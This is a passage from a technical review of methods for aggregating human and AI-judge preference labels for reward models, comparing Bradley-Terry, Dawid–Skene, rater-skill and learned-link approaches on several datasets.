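The larger dataset, FaceAge, has 250,249 comparisons in which 4,091 raters said which of two people looked older. The smaller one has 11,763 comparisons in which 624 raters said which of two passages was harder to read. The people's actual ages and the passages' standardized reading levels provide answers independent of the raters. The table shows the percentage of item pairs that each method put in the correct order.

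| Method | Face ages | Reading difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Plain Bradley-Terry | 79.01 | 68.04 |
| FactorBT | 79.16 | 69.47 |
| Crowd-BT | 79.17 | 70.02 |
| HBTL | 79.20 | 69.53 |
| BoRaEM | 79.21 | 69.59 |

Modelling the raters added at most 0.2 percentage points on face ages and up to 2 points on reading difficulty, where Crowd-BT did best. BoRaEM and HBTL use the same formula for choices, and BoRaEM's clearest advantage over HBTL is speed (7 seconds against 83 on the faces).

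The faces left little to correct, because the dataset's creators had already removed raters who failed on pairs with large age gaps. A short calculation shows why ordinary differences in skill make so little difference. When two items are closely matched, a Boltzmann rater picks the better one with probability of about ½ + βⱼΔ/4. Treating m raters alike then keeps only a share

(Σⱼ βⱼ)² / (m Σⱼ βⱼ²)

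of the information that the best weighting would extract. If skills average 0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.2, that share is 94%. If 44.4% of raters guess and the rest have equal skill, it is 56%. If that 44.4% instead reverse their answers, it is about 1%, because the reversed answers cancel most of the honest ones. A model that recognizes the reversers can turn their answers around and use them.

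Other experiments fit this pattern. Shejole and colleagues added artificial spammers to FaceAge, who made up as much as 44.4% of all raters. Some answered at random, some always chose the same side, and some deliberately gave the wrong answer. Plain Bradley-Terry got much worse, while BoRaEM and HBTL held up best, followed by Crowd-BT and FactorBT.

In simulations without malicious raters, plain Bradley-Terry did better than the rater models when data were scarce. For example, with 500 raters and 2,000 comparisons, each rater gives only four answers, too few to estimate that rater's skill. A developer who has already screened out spammers may therefore gain nothing from these models, or even lose a little.

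None of these tests trained a reward model on text. They fitted a separate reward to each photograph, which works because the average photograph appears in about 55 comparisons. A language model's response may appear in only one comparison, so a developer would have to compute its reward from features, as reward models do. The Crowd-BT and Boltzmann formulas can be used directly in the loss of such a model, but Shejole and colleagues leave that step to future work.

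### Rescaling each rater's loss

Cheng and colleagues study a two-stage method for linear rewards. They assume that rater j chooses response a with probability σ(αⱼ θ*·z), where the ability αⱼ is positive. First, a crowdsourcing model estimates the abilities from the labels. Then the developer fits θ to all the raw labels, using the estimated abilities α̂ⱼ to rescale each rater's loss:

(1/nm) Σᵢ Σⱼ log(1 + exp(−Yᵢⱼ α̂ⱼ θ·zᵢ)).

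Their Proposition 6 shows that the variance of the fitted direction falls as 1/m if the estimated abilities are consistent, meaning that they converge to the true ones as n grows. This matches the rate for raw labels with a correct loss and is faster than the 1/√m rate for majority labels. The result requires the abilities to stay within fixed positive bounds, and it relies on the earlier assumption that the part of z along θ* is independent of the rest.

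The ability estimates can converge at any speed because, under the independence assumption, a wrong curve or a wrong ability changes the length of the fitted vector but not its limiting direction. An error in the abilities only adds some variance, which disappears as the estimates improve. If all the estimates are too high by the same factor, θ shrinks to compensate and nothing else changes.

A developer could use the same reliability estimates to make consensus labels, but the reward model would then learn something different. In the earlier panel, one strong rater chooses A and two weak ones choose B. If their abilities are 2.20, 0.41 and 0.41, their accuracies are 90%, 60% and 60% at a reward difference of 1. The weighted vote gives the hard label A, and training on that label pushes A's reward up without limit. In the rescaled loss, the two dissenting votes still count, so the loss for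 this comparison is smallest when A's reward is only 0.61 higher than B's.

In *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) use rater reliabilities to make consensus labels, with a version of Dawid–Skene that has a third answer for ties. They drop the comparisons it classifies as ties and train a language model directly on the remaining hard labels. They try to preserve some of the disagreement by giving more weight to comparisons on which the reliable raters agree more strongly. With five equally reliable raters, a unanimous vote gets a weight of 0.88, a four-to-one vote 0.64 and a three-to-two vote 0.51.

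These weights make divided comparisons count for less, but they don't change where each comparison's loss is smallest. The loss for a three-to-two label still keeps falling as the reward difference grows towards infinity. If each of the five votes has its own loss term instead, their total loss is smallest at a finite difference.

Both uses depend on good reliability estimates. Huang and colleagues found that most raters with extremely low scores in one dataset had labelled very few comparisons, so the scores reflected a lack of data. More comparisons may not be enough, because agreement on easy comparisons can still inflate a rater's estimated skill under Dawid–Skene, and GLAD's difficulty estimates don't improve as n grows. Proposition 6 assumes consistent ability estimates but doesn't show that either method produces them.

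### Learning the link itself

Skill parameters don't help much if the curve has the wrong shape for everyone. Cheng and colleagues therefore also analyse a procedure that estimates the curve. Statisticians call this a single-index method because choices depend on the features only through the single number θ·z.

1. Estimate a rough direction for θ from a separate part of the data.
2. Compute each comparison's position along that direction, and fit a non-decreasing curve to the raters' choices by least squares. The curve must pass through one half at zero, and its slope can't exceed a fixed limit.
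3. Fit θ again to all the raw labels, with a loss built from the estimated curve.

The procedure can estimate a separate curve for each rater or one curve for all of them. If the rough direction converges to the true one, the estimated curve converges to the true curve, and the final direction again has the 1/m rate. The method can't correct a fit whose starting direction stays wrong, as in the formatting example, where that direction is almost at right angles to accuracy. With Gaussian features, learning the curve would remove only the extra variance that a wrong curve causes, which is small for panels of three to five raters.

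The *Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data* alternates between estimating the scores and the curve instead of estimating each once. It first fits ordinary Bradley-Terry scores, then sorts the pairs by fitted score difference and finds where the observed win rate falls as the difference rises. Suppose differences of 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5 have win rates of 60%, 75% and 70%. The algorithm replaces the last two rates with their average, 72.5%, and joins the resulting points with straight lines. It then refits the scores with the new curve and repeats these steps.

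The problem is no longer convex after the first round. Too many rounds overfit the data, so the number of rounds has to be chosen by cross-validation. The curve can also have flat stretches, where different scores give the same win probability, so the paper ranks items by the sum of their predicted win probabilities, which is a Borda count.

The paper tested the method on simulated players whose win probabilities followed a curve with much heavier tails than the logistic one. With 25 players, 25 matches per pair and 90% of the pairs used for fitting, the rank correlation on the remaining pairs rose from 0.783 to 0.796. Ranking also improved in most tests on football, baseball and tennis results. Part of the improvement comes from declaring ties between players who are too close to rank. The model has no rater parameters, and these tests used no human preference data.

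Replacing the logistic curve with a flexible one can leave a ranking undetermined instead of correcting it. In the earlier four-response example, the logistic fit wrongly ranked B above A. A beat D 88.6% of the time, B beat C and C beat D 79.6% of the time each, and A and B were never compared. With a flexible curve, these rates imply that A's lead over D is larger than B's lead over C, but not whether it is more than twice as large. B's lead over D is exactly twice its lead over C, so the data don't determine whether A or B is better. A more flexible loss needs more varied comparisons to determine the ranking.

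Kallus (2025), in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, states a condition that resolves this ambiguity. For enough sets of three responses, all three pairs must have a chance of appearing in the data. The reward difference between the first and third responses must equal the sum of the other two differences, and with enough such sets, this requirement fixes the curve's shape. Kallus uses the result to train language models without assuming that shape in advance. One of the proposed methods alternates between estimating the curve from the current policy's implied rewards and using it to improve the policy. Another compares pairs with each other and assumes only that larger reward differences go with more frequent wins, so it doesn't need the curve.

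Kallus tested these methods on simulated preferences, in 1,000 runs of 1,000 comparisons each. In the most misspecified setting, raters chose the better option 56% of the time at a reward difference of 1 and 94% of the time at a difference of 2. Raters who add 1.5 to the reward of the response shown first would produce the same curve if the display order were random. Direct preference optimization, which assumes the logistic curve, did well when that curve was correct and got worse as the true curve differed more from it. The method that re-estimates the curve did best at every level of misspecification.

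### One reward for every rater

The methods correct different errors.

| Method | What it corrects | What it still gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd-BT | Raters who reverse or guess at different rates | Carelessness that depends on the comparison |
| Boltzmann-rational model (HBTL, BoRaEM) | Raters who differ in how well they tell responses apart | Careless mistakes on easy pairs |
| FactorBT | Raters who respond to listed irrelevant features | Biases that nobody listed |
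| Two-stage rescaling | Differences in ability | A curve that isn't logistic, and inconsistent ability estimates |
| Learned link | A wrong curve | Choices that depend on more than the reward difference |

These methods all assume that the raters share one reward. Dong and colleagues use a more realistic model, in which each rater has a separate utility for each response and the developer fits one reward to the pooled answers. Differences between raters' utilities don't affect the data in the same way as a wrong link function, so learning the link can't correct for them.

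The three-response example, in which people prefer different answer lengths, shows this. The non-decreasing curve that best fits their choices treats A and B as tied but gives B a slightly higher score, so the fit still ranks B above A, although most people prefer A.

A Boltzmann model with free skills does put A first if each rater labels all three pairs, but it does so by counting the answers of people who like short responses as votes for long ones. The order A, B, C perfectly describes the preferences of the 51% who like long responses, and its reverse perfectly describes those of the 30% who like short ones, so the best fit gives that 30% negative skill. Requiring skills to be positive would only reduce their influence to zero. The model was designed to detect saboteurs, but it can't distinguish them from people with the opposite taste.

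A single number per rater also can't capture how a rater's expertise varies by subject. Liu and colleagues point out that the usual rationality parameter stays the same in every context. A doctor who judges medical answers well and code badly gets one skill estimate for both, so the fit gives the doctor's labels too little weight on medicine and too much on code.

Modelling the raters doesn't remove shared biases either. In the earlier example, a bloc of raters always chose the longer response, which was usually the better one. If the reward differences are so large that only their direction matters, Crowd-BT's average loss per label is 0.49 for a reward that follows quality and 0.43 for one that follows length. The fit therefore favours length, as Dawid–Skene did, because the bloc's answers are the most predictable.

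FactorBT could avoid this if the developer listed length among the irrelevant features. The model could then attribute the bloc's choices to length alone, and a reward that follows quality would have the lowest loss, at 0.39. But the developer would have to decide in advance that length shouldn't count, and some of the people who choose longer answers may really want them.

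## What preference datasets and reward-model experiments show

The guarantee for majority labels holds as m, the number of raters per comparison, grows without limit. In practice m is often 1. The experiments in *ResponseRank* (2025) start from a dataset with four labels per comparison and keep one at random, to imitate typical data collection for RLHF. Few datasets have several labels per comparison, and in those the panels are small and the raters often disagree.

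### Panels of three to five

Two widely used open datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, have several human labels for every comparison. The agreement figures below come from Zhang and colleagues.

| | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 10,461 | about 12,000 |
| Raters per comparison | 4 | 3 to 5 |
| Task | Pick a response or call a tie | Score each response from 1 to 5 |
| Agreement (weighted kappa) | 0.268 | 0.389 |
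| Handling of disagreement | Majority vote | Public version leaves out comparisons with high disagreement |

Two of MultiPref's four raters are experts with a graduate degree in the relevant field, and the other two are ordinary crowdworkers. Weighted kappa measures agreement, counting large disagreements more heavily than small ones. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

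These kappas give rough accuracies if we assume that raters choose between only two answers, are equally accurate and err independently. Kappa then equals the square of their reliability, as in the pairwise agreement formula for Dawid–Skene, which implies that raters are right about 76% of the time in MultiPref and 81% in HelpSteer2. With four raters of 76% accuracy and split votes settled by coin toss, the majority label is wrong on about 15% of comparisons. Getting that below 1% would take 17 raters per comparison, and more where the responses are close. About 26% of individual answers in MultiPref are ties, so typically only three of the four raters choose one response over the other.

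Low agreement among raters doesn't always mean the data is bad. Coyne argues that agreement is a sensible check when raters are supposed to converge on a fact or on the developer's standard. If they are supposed to represent a varied population, we have no reason to expect them to agree.

Dawid–Skene needs raters who judged the same comparisons, and MultiPref's raters overlap little. Its 227 raters gave about 184 labels each. If the work was spread evenly, any two of them judged only two or three of the same comparisons, so estimates of their accuracy will be rough. HelpSteer2's public version leaves out contested comparisons. This makes the remaining majority labels more reliable, but it also removes near-ties, which are the most informative comparisons for estimating the direction of the reward.

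Dawid–Skene often can't be used on older datasets, because estimating a rater's error rate requires knowing which labels that rater gave. Chhan, Novoseller and Lawhern (2024) point out in *Crowd-PrefRL* that OpenAI's 2022 work on InstructGPT treated labels from many people as if one person had given them, and that Anthropic's public data from the same year doesn't identify the raters.

### Majority labels against raw labels

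Zhang and colleagues trained Bradley-Terry reward models from Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MultiPref and HelpSteer2, once with majority labels and once with every rater's label as a separate example. They tested the models on 500 held-out comparisons per dataset, scored against all the raters' answers. On MultiPref, the model trained on majority labels agreed with 66.3% of the answers, and the model trained on raw labels agreed with 64.8%. On HelpSteer2, the figures were 68.3% and 67.8%. With 500 comparisons, an accuracy can have a standard error of up to 2 points, so neither gap is convincing.

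The models differ more clearly in confidence. On MultiPref comparisons where no rater opposed the majority's choice, the majority-label model gave its preferred response an average probability of 79%, and the raw-label model gave its own 67%. These probabilities correspond to reward differences of 1.32 and 0.71, a ratio of about 1.9. The theory for Gaussian features predicts a ratio of about 1.6 for three votes, or for four votes with ties broken by coin toss. On HelpSteer2, the probabilities were 75% and 72%, and the ratio was only 1.2.

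Training on raw labels also didn't teach the model which comparisons divide people. Zhang and colleagues used the size of the reward difference to identify comparisons on which raters strongly disagreed, and measured success by the area under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is guessing. Whether trained on raw or majority labels, the models scored between 0.44 and 0.49. On MultiPref, raw labels made the model less confident overall, but not specifically on the comparisons that divided raters. A model that predicted a mean and a spread for each response scored higher, with 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2, and was about as accurate as the majority-label model. The dissenting votes therefore contain usable information, but a single reward per response wasn't enough to extract it.

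Fang and colleagues ran a larger comparison, training Bradley-Terry models on vote shares and on majority labels. Vote shares are equivalent to raw labels under this loss, with a tie counting as half a vote for each side. They dropped comparisons that split evenly. They tested the models on RewardBench, which covers chat, safety and reasoning, and on PPE-P, which contains real people's preferences. Each cell below gives the result for vote shares first, then for majority labels.

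| Training data | Model size | RewardBench accuracy (%) | PPE-P accuracy (%) | PPE-P cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 1B | 44.7 / 58.6 | 55.6 / 56.2 | 0.70 / 0.89 |
| HelpSteer2 | 1B | 72.2 / 73.5 | 57.3 / 57.4 | 0.68 / 0.68 |
| HelpSteer3 | 1B | 69.1 / 64.8 | 59.0 / 59.0 | 0.88 / 1.00 |
| PersonalLLM | 1B | 71.3 / 68.6 | 57.5 / 58.5 | 0.76 / 1.23 |
| MultiPref | 8B | 72.6 / 69.0 | 60.4 / 59.9 | 0.66 / 0.91 |
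| HelpSteer2 | 8B | 87.1 / 85.1 | 60.4 / 60.0 | 0.73 / 0.67 |

Neither kind of label consistently produces a more accurate reward model. The largest gap is 14 points in favour of majority labels on RewardBench, but the small model trained on the other labels did worse than guessing there, so the gap probably reflects a failed training run more than the labels. On PPE-P, the accuracies never differ by more than about a point.

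Models trained on vote shares are better calibrated than those trained on majority labels, except on HelpSteer2. On the other three datasets, the models trained on majority labels all had a cross-entropy considerably worse than 0.69, the score of a model that always answers 50% (lower is better). Zhang and colleagues also found little difference in confidence on HelpSteer2. Its majority labels and vote shares are more similar because its raters agree more and the public version, which Fang and colleagues used, lacks the most contested comparisons.

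PersonalLLM is a special case because its ten "raters" are reward models. It has the largest panels in the table and the largest loss of calibration, as one would expect if rewards grow with the number of votes.

Coyne's account of what labels are for suggests that hard labels should do better when answers are right or wrong, and vote shares when the aim is to describe a community's preferences. None of these results clearly follows that pattern, but they are a weak test of Coyne's argument because all the models learned from general preference data.

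Fang and colleagues also used the reward models to improve a small language model, and measured the results with a separate 13-billion-parameter reward model. When the reward models were used only to pick the best of several responses, vote shares and majority labels did about equally well. Under reinforcement learning, the language model trained with majority labels soon got worse, while the one trained with vote shares held up better. Inflated rewards don't change which response scores highest, so they would explain the difference, particularly if both runs used the only penalty strength the paper lists, 0.02. A run with a stronger penalty for the majority-label model would have tested this explanation.

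Neither study used Dawid–Skene aggregation. Both used real labels, so they involve rater noise and, almost certainly, some misspecification of the loss. Their results can't separate the two because nobody knows the curve the raters actually followed.

### Weighting or removing unreliable raters

Researchers can check a consensus label against the truth when the raters are simulated. Chhan and colleagues simulated crowds of 7, 11 and 15 raters who compared short clips of simulated robots moving. Most of the raters were wrong on 15% to 40% of comparisons, roughly the range that an earlier study found for people. They tested the spectral meta-learner, a method related to Dawid–Skene. It computes the covariance between each pair of raters' answers, then weights the raters' votes by the entries of the resulting matrix's leading eigenvector.

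If errors are independent, the spectral weights are proportional to each rater's reliability, 2p − 1, where p is the rater's accuracy. A rater with accuracy 0.9 then counts four times as much as one with accuracy 0.6. These weights are less extreme than the log-odds weights of Dawid–Skene, which use the same evidence but give a ratio of 5.4.

Across 100 random crowds of each size, the weighted vote beat the majority vote in about 90% of cases, usually by less than 4 percentage points. The advantage grew with the spread in the raters' skill. Chhan and colleagues then trained robots with labels from two crowds of 15. In one, weighting reduced label errors by about 4 points and led to better movement on all three tasks, with results close to those from perfect labels on two of them. In the other, the two votes were about equally accurate, and weighting helped very little. The robot results are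 averages that leave out the best two and worst two of every ten runs.

A small gain in label accuracy can matter more here than with a fixed dataset. The robot's behaviour determines which clips the raters see next, so a better reward early on leads to more useful comparisons later. Chhan and colleagues suggest that this compounding explains the gains.

In another of their experiments, eleven raters wanted a simulated hopper to run forward and four wanted it to jump high. Early in training, the weights separated the two groups, with the boundary near zero. Like Dawid–Skene, the method can therefore give a minority negative weights and count its votes in reverse. Later the hopper learned to do both, the groups stopped disagreeing, and the separation disappeared. Chhan and colleagues propose using the weights to find such groups and learn a reward for each. With groups of 110 and 40 raters,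 they recovered both groups' labels almost without error.

Chhan and colleagues simulate raters who differ in how random their choices are and who also make accidental mistakes. Their pooled answers don't follow the logistic curve that the loss assumes, so the loss is somewhat misspecified. But the experiment trains only on two kinds of consensus label and on perfect labels, not on the raw labels, so it can't show whether aggregation compensated for the misspecification. Every rater also labelled every comparison, which is rarely possible with people.

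Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, consider the opposite situation, in which ordinary users judge responses to their own questions and each comparison has one label. Dawid–Skene can't learn anything about the raters from such data. Cai and Li get around this by generating the two responses with different models, A and B, where A is known to be better on average. If attentive people prefer A with probability μ, a user with attentiveness η picks A with probability

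½ + η(μ − ½).

An attentive user (η = 1) follows the general preference, and an inattentive one (η = 0) picks either option with equal probability. An EM algorithm estimates how attentiveness varies across users, and then estimates each user's attentiveness only from how often that user picked A.

This works well only if the models differ enough. Suppose μ is 0.98 and each user makes 50 choices. A user with attentiveness 0.98 will pick A about 49 times, and one with attentiveness 0.2 about 30 times. If μ is 0.74, the counts are about 37 and 27, which are harder to tell apart. If the models are equally good, both users pick A about 25 times. The developer also has to know μ, at least roughly, because a fully attentive user with μ = 0.6 behaves just like a user with attentiveness 0.2 and μ = 1. Cai and Li suggest estimating μ from a few dozen expert labels.

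One experiment tested the idea with 400 simulated users and 50 comparisons each, using a reward model to decide what an attentive user would choose. Qwen2.5-7B was then trained by direct preference optimization, either on all the labels or only on those from the 80% of users who seemed most attentive. The table shows the share of test prompts on which the trained model beat the original.

| Prompts | Users | All labels | Most attentive 80% |
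|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | One in five inattentive | 63% | 67% |
| UltraFeedback | Attentiveness varies smoothly | 58% | 64% |
| HelpSteer3 | One in five inattentive | 67% | 73% |
| HelpSteer3 | Attentiveness varies smoothly | 67% | 68% |

Removing a fifth of the data helped every time. When Cai and Li used two equally good copies of the same model, the method had no way to identify attentive users, so filtering had no effect (59% with or without it). Filtering by the users' true attentiveness would have given 67%.

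Cai and Li also test rater noise. Their simulated users are as likely to err on an obvious comparison as on a close one. The users' choices are therefore far from a logistic curve, and the loss is misspecified whether or not the developer filters raters. Cai and Li don't vary the curve or make consensus labels, but their results show that a developer can improve single-label data by removing raters, without paying for repeated labels.

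### Panels of AI judges

Developers now get many preference labels from language models, which makes large panels cheap. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a recent example, the data for a family of open reward models. Several language models each judge every selected comparison more than once. The developers combine each model's repeated answers, then combine the results across models to reduce the effect of any one model's bias. People check a smaller set with search engines and other tools. Their labels serve as examples for the AI judges and as a test that shows where the reward model needs more data. The developers train the final reward models on 26 million comparisons, using only the Bradley-Terry loss.

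Asking one model the same question repeatedly removes only the randomness in its answers, so the value of a panel of models depends on how much their errors overlap.

The closest test of Dawid–Skene on preference labels is by Ai and colleagues, who combined the verdicts of four AI judges on 56,380 comparisons from UltraFeedback. Each panel included either the stronger or the weaker model from each of four families, giving 16 possible panels. Dawid–Skene matched the reference labels more often than majority voting in 15 of the 16 panels, and its average advantage across all 16 was 1.6 percentage points. With the four stronger models, Dawid–Skene matched the reference labels on 73.1% of comparisons and majority voting on 72.2%.

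Their own method beat Dawid–Skene in every panel, by 0.8 points on average. It gives each judge a single accuracy, chosen so that the predicted rates of agreement between judges match the observed ones, and then takes the log-odds-weighted vote. Its advantage is surprising because some of the weaker judges had a strong position bias, which Dawid–Skene's confusion matrices can represent and a single accuracy can't. On another dataset, GPT-3.5 chose the first option 76% of the time and the smallest Qwen model only 21%. With so many comparisons, random error in the estimates can't explain the gap between the two methods. Mistakes shared between judges might, since they violate the independence that Dawid–Skene's likelihood assumes.

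The agreement figures suggest that the judges make many of the same errors. The four stronger judges were unanimous on 48% of the comparisons. None of them was right more than 73.1% of the time, so if their errors had been independent, they would have been unanimous on at most 29%.

A rough calculation turns this into a number of effective votes. Suppose the judges are right 70% of the time on average, and use the beta-binomial distribution, a standard model for correlated yes-or-no outcomes. A correlation of about 0.3 between any two judges' correctness would then produce the observed unanimity. When m votes have a correlation of ρ, their average is about as precise as that of

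m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent votes. Four judges are therefore worth about two, 17 are worth about three, and no number of judges with this correlation is worth more than 3.3.

Some of that correlation comes from easy comparisons that every judge gets right. Some may come from mistakes in the reference labels, which Liu and colleagues say UltraFeedback's creators produced automatically. If the reference label is wrong and all four judges are right, the judges appear to share an error. The judges are also older models, so their accuracies are weak evidence of how accurate current models are.

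Ai and colleagues' results with a larger panel fit the calculation. With all eight models, the majority vote was right on 70.2% of comparisons, down from 72.2% with only the four stronger ones. The added models were weaker and contributed little new information. Weighting the votes raised accuracy to 72.4%, still below the best single judge's 73.1%.

Bigger panels don't solve the problem on Chatbot Arena either. Ba and colleagues found that the majority of a 17-judge panel was wrong 34% of the time. If the judges were independent and equally accurate, each would have to be right only about 55% of the time to produce that error rate. Ba and colleagues call it "correlation collapse" when a panel seems confident because its members share a bias. They designed a risk score that also considers whether a verdict changes when the responses swap places or the instructions change. In the half of comparisons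 this score rated safest, the majority was still wrong 19.5% of the time, slightly better than the 22% for the half Dawid–Skene was most certain about.

The theorem on majority labels depends less on the number of judges than on whether the fraction of wrong labels keeps falling as judges are added. When judges make the same errors, that fraction levels off, and Dawid–Skene can give more weight to the judges who make them. Human-checked comparisons, like those in Skywork's pipeline, are useful partly because they can reveal errors the judges have in common.

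The experiments by Ai and colleagues and by Ba and colleagues measure noise in the labels. Neither group trained a reward model on its consensus labels or used a preference loss.

### Dawid–Skene labels under a wrong loss

None of these six studies trains a reward model on Dawid–Skene labels with a deliberately wrong preference loss. In their work on inconsistent feedback, Huang and colleagues did train a language model on labels from a version of Dawid–Skene, but they studied unreliable raters rather than the shape of the choice curve. Such an experiment may exist outside this small group of papers.

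This experiment would not be hard to run. A researcher could choose a known reward, simulate raters who guess on some comparisons or follow a heavy-tailed curve, and fit the Bradley-Terry loss to raw labels, majority labels and Dawid–Skene labels with three, five and seven raters each. Repeating the fits with raters who follow the logistic curve would separate the effect of the wrong loss from that of noise. The feature differences should not be Gaussian, because if they were, the fitted direction would be correct with all three kinds of labels. The test set would need pairs of responses that are never compared directly in the training data, like A and B in the earlier four-response example.
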